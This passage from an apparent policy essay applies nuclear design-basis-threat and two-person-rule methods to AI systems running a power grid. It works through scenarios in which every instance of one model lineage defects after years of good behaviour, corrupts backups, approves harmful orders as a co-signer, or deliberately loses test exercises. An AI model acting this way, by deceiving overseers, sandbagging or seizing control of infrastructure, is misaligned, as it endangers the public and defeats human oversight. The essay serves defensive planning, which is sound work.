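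Bunn's reply, *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), agreed that guards affect one another's performance but argued that more of them could still help. A small force may have too few people for a two-person rule, while a larger one has enough. Russia's nuclear weapons guards even use a three-person rule. One traitor among five guards facing three attackers would be a serious problem, but one among 20 guards should make little difference.

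Bunn also showed that the result on shirking depends heavily on the formula used. In Sagan's example, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If one effective guard is enough to stop an attack, two guards succeed 84% of the time and six never do. Bunn instead assumed that each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current value. Five guards then succeed about 92% of the time, and larger forces become less effective only gradually.

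Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's reasons in a computer simulation. Hiring more guards let in more infiltrators, and security fell before it reached the desired level. Shirking made this worse. Overconfidence did no damage by itself but left the site more exposed to infiltrators. But Ghaffarzadegan assumed that supervision capacity did not grow with the number of guards, which makes infiltration more likely. In CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), Sagan recalled that his exchange with Bunn had made both of them realise how little good empirical work existed on the question.

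Sagan's reasons apply differently to AI signatories. Extra copies add no new disposition to defect, because they share the first instance's. They can still cause overconfidence, for instance if an operator lets a model control more circuit breakers because two instances must sign each order. A model from another lineage adds a possible attacker. It cannot carry out an attack alone if it can only approve or refuse orders, but if it also has its own access to the breakers, the operator must guard against two systems instead of one. A person who signs after two AI approvals may shirk, assuming the checking is already done.

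### What could count as the second person

The Air Force instruction on escorts also barred two people from forming a team if both had only interim certification under the personnel reliability programme. An infrastructure rule could likewise bar two instances of one model lineage from providing both signatures. The second signature would have to come from a model of another lineage, a person or a fixed mechanism. A fixed mechanism is a device that software cannot alter, such as a timer that delays an order or a hard-wired limit on how much power an AI system can switch off in an hour.

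If the first signatory has a 1% chance of going wrong in a year, the choices compare as follows:

| Second signatory | Yearly chance that a harmful order goes through | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Another instance of the same model | About 1% | Little beyond computing time |
| A model of another lineage | 0.01% if independent, 0.11% if they share a tenth of the risk | A second supplier, and tests after every upgrade |
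| A person | 0.1% if attentive, nearly 1% if approval is a habit | Wages and delay |
| A fixed mechanism | Almost zero for orders beyond its limit, 1% for orders within it | Inflexibility |

Sandia National Laboratories says that no number of purely procedural checks would be enough to prevent an accidental nuclear explosion, and considers at least one engineered control essential. Nancy Leveson, of the Knight–Leveson experiment, reaches a similar conclusion in the Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*. She would exclude AI from nuclear command systems because nobody can give sufficient assurance that it is safe, and would use simple hardware instead of software where possible. A power grid needs more flexibility than a missile silo, so fixed limits could cover only the most dangerous actions.

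As with unanimous voting, a hostile co-signer could block any order, so the two-person rule suits actions that can safely wait. For emergencies, people could approve responses in advance, for example by setting how much demand an AI system may cut off when the grid's frequency falls.

The decisions that most deserve a second signature are rare and hard to reverse, such as changing the settings of protective relays, replacing backups, editing the restoration plan, installing a new version of a model and making very large payments. Suppose an operator's AI systems take 10,000 actions a day and a proper review takes 15 minutes. Reviewing every action would take 2,500 hours a day, the work of more than 300 people. Reviewing the 20 most dangerous would take five hours, and the reviewer would have time to check each one against instruments and records that the AI systems do not control.

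NIST's separation of access from audit matters here too. Neither AI signatory should manage the accounts or the software that counts the approvals, because a system that can create accounts could supply its own second signature.

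## Design basis threats as a way to specify the adversary

A grid operator cannot tell whether reviewing 20 orders a day is enough, or whether it needs two lineages or seven, until someone decides what these measures must withstand. Governments decide this for nuclear plants by describing the adversary in a design basis threat.

### Choosing accidents and choosing adversaries

Nuclear engineers also design plants to survive specified accidents, called design basis accidents, without endangering the public. One example is the sudden break of a large cooling pipe. Engineers choose these accidents by physics and likelihood. They can calculate how fast water would escape from the pipe, and they can leave out combinations of independent faults that are too rare to matter.

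A saboteur could cause a combination of failures on purpose. Officials who write a design basis threat therefore ask what an adversary could do, and with what people, tools and inside help, even if nobody has done it yet. In the US Code of Federal Regulations, the *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* has one section on design basis accidents and a separate one on attacks and destructive acts.

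### The American nuclear threat

Design basis threats have been part of US nuclear regulation since 1979, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule*. One covers sabotage that could release radiation, and the other covers theft of material that could be used in a nuclear weapon. The public version, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope* (10 CFR 73.1), describes much the same attackers for both:

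| Attribute | What a plant must assume |
|---|---|
| Number | One group, several groups or separate individuals, using one entrance or many; the public text gives no number of people |
| Skills | Military training, willingness to kill or die, and enough knowledge to find the equipment that matters |
| Equipment | Automatic weapons with silencers, explosives, incapacitating agents, land vehicles and boats, and vehicle bombs |
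| Insider help | Someone who passes on information, disables alarms, lets the attackers in or joins the fighting |
| Cyber capability | "A cyber attack", with no further detail |

The text also lists "an internal threat" separately from insiders who help an outside force. This category would be the closest match for a hostile AI controller, but the public text does not specify the number of insiders or their access. It describes attacks on a single site and does not mention an adversary that strikes 50 plants on the same night.

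The Nuclear Regulatory Commission revises the design basis threat when it thinks the danger has changed. In April 2003, after the attacks of September 2001, it ordered plants to prepare for a stronger adversary. Its later rule, *Design Basis Threat*, added similar requirements to the general regulations, drawing on experience with the orders.

Under 10 CFR 50.13, nuclear plant owners do not have to design against attacks by an enemy of the United States, such as a foreign army, because defending the country is the government's job. They must still prepare to limit the damage from some attacks larger than the design basis threat, for example through the B.5.b measures.

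### Mock attacks

The NRC tests plants with force-on-force exercises, in which the guards defend the site against mock attackers with the attributes in the design basis threat. The attackers go after a target set, the smallest combination of equipment and operator actions whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or drain the pool that cools spent fuel.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission ran 33 exercises during 18 inspections in 2025, according to its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*. The defence was effective in 30, marginal in one and ineffective in two. Three more exercises were cancelled. The scenarios deliberately probe each site's possible weaknesses, so the 33 exercises were not a random sample. If they had been, the true share of marginal or ineffective defences could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 24%.

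These results are meaningful because the description of the attackers is fixed. Without one, a plant might win or lose only because the testers had brought too weak or too strong a force. However, the results come from an older inspection programme. The commission has since approved many changes to its oversight, most of them effective from July 2026, to remove duplication and reduce the burden on owners.

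### The international method

Other countries can use the IAEA's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, a guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency. A government first collects intelligence on everyone who might attack nuclear sites. It then writes the design basis threat in five steps:

1. Select the adversaries who could cause unacceptable harm and might want to.
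2. Group them into types and list the attributes of each type.
3. Adjust the attributes for policy reasons, such as caution or cost.
4. Tailor them to a particular site or activity.
5. Consult those affected and settle the final text.

Several of the guide's rules suit AI well. Under the guide, officials should not drop an adversary from consideration because existing defences would stop it, since an owner might later remove those defences as unnecessary. They should also hesitate to drop a highly capable adversary because it seems to lack a motive. Even for less dangerous sites, a government should consider writing a design basis threat if it knows of a highly capable threat whose intentions are unknown. The AI models that might run a power grid can fairly be described that way.

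The guide also warns against combining the worst attributes of every known adversary, because the threat should be one that could really exist. It suggests reviewing the threat every 12 to 18 months, and sooner after an important event. The government takes over the main responsibility for threats above a certain level of capability, although the plant's owner may still have to help.

### The grid's rule on physical attack

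CIP-014, the standard on physical attack for American grid companies, contains no common design basis threat. The Congressional Research Service's *NERC Standards for Bulk Power Physical Security* (2018) describes a 2013 rifle attack on a substation in Metcalf, California, as a turning point. In March 2014, the energy regulator FERC ordered NERC to write a standard, which covers substations whose loss could make the grid unstable, split it uncontrollably or start a cascade of failures. The version in force in May 2026 requires owners to evaluate the threats to each of these substations and its vulnerabilities themselves, according to slides by Mejia (2026), an analyst at the Texas regional regulator.

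According to TRC's *NERC Files Report on Effectiveness on CIP-014 Physical Security Standard*, NERC found that companies assessed their risks inconsistently because the CIP-014 standard was not specific enough. NERC planned to clarify the standard but did not recommend a common minimum level of protection, preferring to let companies consider each site's location and importance. A draft successor, NERC's *CIP-014-4* (2025), would have owners use set criteria to identify the important substations at least every 36 months. This would make the list of sites more consistent, but companies could still prepare for very different attackers.

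### An AI threat for one grid operator

A design basis threat for AI defection needs to specify the number of defectors, their lineage and their existing access. These matter far more than the weapons and vehicles used to describe armed intruders.

Suppose a regional grid has 20 power stations of 500 MW each. Winter demand peaks at 9,000 MW, which leaves 1,000 MW spare. Hospitals, water pumps and other essential users need 2,500 MW, and the regulator requires the operator to restore their supply within 24 hours of an attack.

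One AI instance runs each station. Four more run the main control centre, run the backup centre, check the main centre's orders, and maintain the software backups and restoration plan. Lineage A runs 12 stations and does all four central jobs. Lineage B runs the other eight stations. A regulator could write two threats for this operator:

| Field | Any one system | Every instance of one lineage |
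|---|---|---|
| How many defect | 1 of 24 | 16 of 24, if the lineage is A |
| Which lineages | A or B | All of A and none of B, or the reverse |
| Access they already hold | One station or one central job | For A, 12 stations and all four central jobs |
| Knowledge of the defences | The procedures for its own job | The restoration plan and the checks staff make |
| Communication | None with other defectors | Ordinary data links, or a public cue if staff cut the links |
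| How long they can wait | Days | Years, with good behaviour until a winter peak |
| What they want | To disable what it runs | To stop people from regaining control |

Some of these values are better supported than others. The operator can fill in the access and lineage fields from its own records. The communication field is based on the experiments in which copies of a model often made the same choice without exchanging messages. Nobody has shown that models would wait for years, but the IAEA's method allows officials to assume more than the evidence shows, as a precaution. Assuming that every instance defects is also cautious, though the defence would hardly be easier if one or two of the 16 did not defect.

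The last field affects the choice of targets. A system trying to keep running needs electricity for its own servers, so it might cut off control rooms and repair depots while protecting the supply to data centres. One trying to cause as much damage as possible would have no reason to protect that supply. A regulator that cannot tell which aim is more likely should test against both.

The operator can now test its defences against each threat:

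| Defence | Any one system defects | All of lineage A defects |
|---|---|---|
| Spare generation | Passes: the grid loses at most 500 MW | Fails: the grid loses 6,000 MW |
| Backup control centre | Passes: staff switch to it | Fails: it is hostile too |
| Second signature | Passes: the checker refuses a harmful order | Fails: the checker approves it |
| Four islands of five stations | Passes: the other islands can help | Fails if each island has three stations run by A |
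| Software backups | Passes: clean copies replace the defector's software | Fails: A has altered the copies |
| Borrowed crews | Passes: neighbours can help one station | Fails if the neighbours also run A |
| Hard-wired protective relays | Passes | Passes for protecting equipment, but supplies no power |

The results in the middle column depend on staff stepping in. A hostile checker could refuse every order, so staff must be able to overrule it. An instance that maintains the backups could ruin them, but the other 23 systems would still be working, so staff would have time to make new copies if they noticed the damage. If staff can do both, an auditor who tested only for a single defector would approve the whole design.

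Reassigning three of the 24 jobs to lineage B would make a large difference. Suppose B runs the backup centre, the order checking and the software backups, and A then defects. B's eight stations can generate 4,000 MW, 1,500 MW more than essential users need, and the backup centre can coordinate them using a clean restoration plan. Staff would have to disconnect A's 12 stations with switches that software cannot operate, and at least one of B's stations would have to be able to start without outside power. Most other customers would wait much longer than a day for power.

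If B defects instead, A still has the main centre and 6,000 MW. The design therefore meets the 24-hour requirement against either lineage alone, provided staff can work quickly enough. It fails if both defect together, however the two lineages are arranged. Under the IAEA's approach, the government would take the main responsibility for this larger threat, for example by keeping some power stations that people can run without AI.

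The operator would still need an equivalent of the mock attack. Human testers could use all of lineage A's permissions on an isolated copy of the control system, while staff try to restore essential supplies with what remains. A should not play the attacker, because a model that was waiting to defect could lose on purpose.

### Existing work on loss of control

Researchers have begun to plan for AI emergencies, but they have not specified an adversary in this detail. In a RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) define loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain "an autonomous, general-purpose AI". They found no agreement on which warning signs matter and no clear threshold for declaring an emergency. They warn that containment might fail if AI systems gain control of significant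 resources before anyone detects the danger, and they recommend shared criteria for detection, agreed procedures for raising the alarm and regular exercises. Neither their key findings nor their recommendations specify correlated defection or the number of systems a government should expect to face.

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), from the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for signs of attack. It lists seven warning signs, including deception, self-preservation and attempts to acquire resources without permission. The list comes closer to describing correlated defection, because its examples include AI systems that coordinate with one another to escape controls and instances of a model that coordinate misleading answers. But it doesn't specify how many instances might take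 part, which lineages they might come from or what access they might have.

Their scale runs from level 0, with no warning signs, to level 5, where control has broken down and corrective measures no longer work. The levels in between depend largely on observed incidents. This suits the gradually growing danger that the institute's working group expected. But a lineage that behaved well for years could take a country from a low level to level 5 in one evening. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recognise part of this problem when they warn that there may be too little time to contain a severe incident after detecting it.

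A warning scale and a design basis threat would work well together. The IAEA suggests agreeing in advance on extra security measures for each level of alert. For example, a grid operator could revoke a lineage's most dangerous permissions as soon as another operator reports that it has misbehaved. RAND's Day After AGI exercises, which simulate senior American officials responding to an AI crisis, could test the government's part of the response.

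### Objections to a written threat

Companies can easily treat a minimum requirement as a maximum. If the regulator specifies one lineage, a company has little reason to pay for protection against two, and an adversary only needs to be slightly stronger than the specified threat. Operators without a written threat also limit their protection, but usually without explaining why. When companies each decided for themselves under CIP-014, their assessments were inconsistent. A regulator can reduce the problem by adding a margin to the specified threat and by requiring plans to limit the damage from larger attacks.

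The NRC withholds the details of serious security findings from the public to avoid helping attackers, but this also prevents outsiders from judging whether the tests are hard enough. Such secrecy may not work against AI, because the systems that run a grid could read a threat document stored on the grid's computers. Publishing the general template and the overall test results would let outsiders check the assumptions, and operators could keep records of particular sites' weak points only on paper. Defences that still work when the adversary knows about them, such as a switch that software cannot reach, need less secrecy.

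Those who pay for protection have a reason to argue for a weaker adversary. The IAEA openly allows governments to lower the capabilities in a design basis threat because of cost, and asks them to consider operators' views. A current dispute shows this pressure on nuclear security more generally. In June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed security rules meant to be more efficient. The commission's *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements* promises to concentrate on credible risks and reduce unnecessary burdens while keeping protection strong. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) replies that the changes would let owners dramatically weaken their defences and are meant to save them money.

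AI developers would have the same interest as operators, since few would want an official document to assume that every copy of their model might turn hostile. The IAEA's process offers some protection, because officials assess possible adversaries before they consider cost and must record why they excluded any. A regulator that narrowed the assumed AI threat from a whole lineage to a single system would at least have to explain the change. It would also help if the agency that assesses the threat were not responsible for keeping electricity cheap.

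AI may also change too fast for any written description to stay accurate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that the length of tasks models can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would grow tenfold in 12 months and 32-fold in 18 months, the shortest and longest review intervals the IAEA suggests. The tasks mostly involve software, so the figures don't measure skill at sabotage, but a design basis threat based on last year's models could still be badly out of date.

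However, the most important fields in the grid example do not depend directly on how capable the models are. Lineage A controls 12 stations because the operator assigned them to it, and only the operator can change that number. A regulator could therefore require a new assessment whenever an operator upgrades a model or gives it more access. For the fields that do depend on capability, the regulator could assume from the start that the adversary knows the grid well and finds the most damaging attack. Researchers had already used a laptop to find such attacks on a real grid in 2009.
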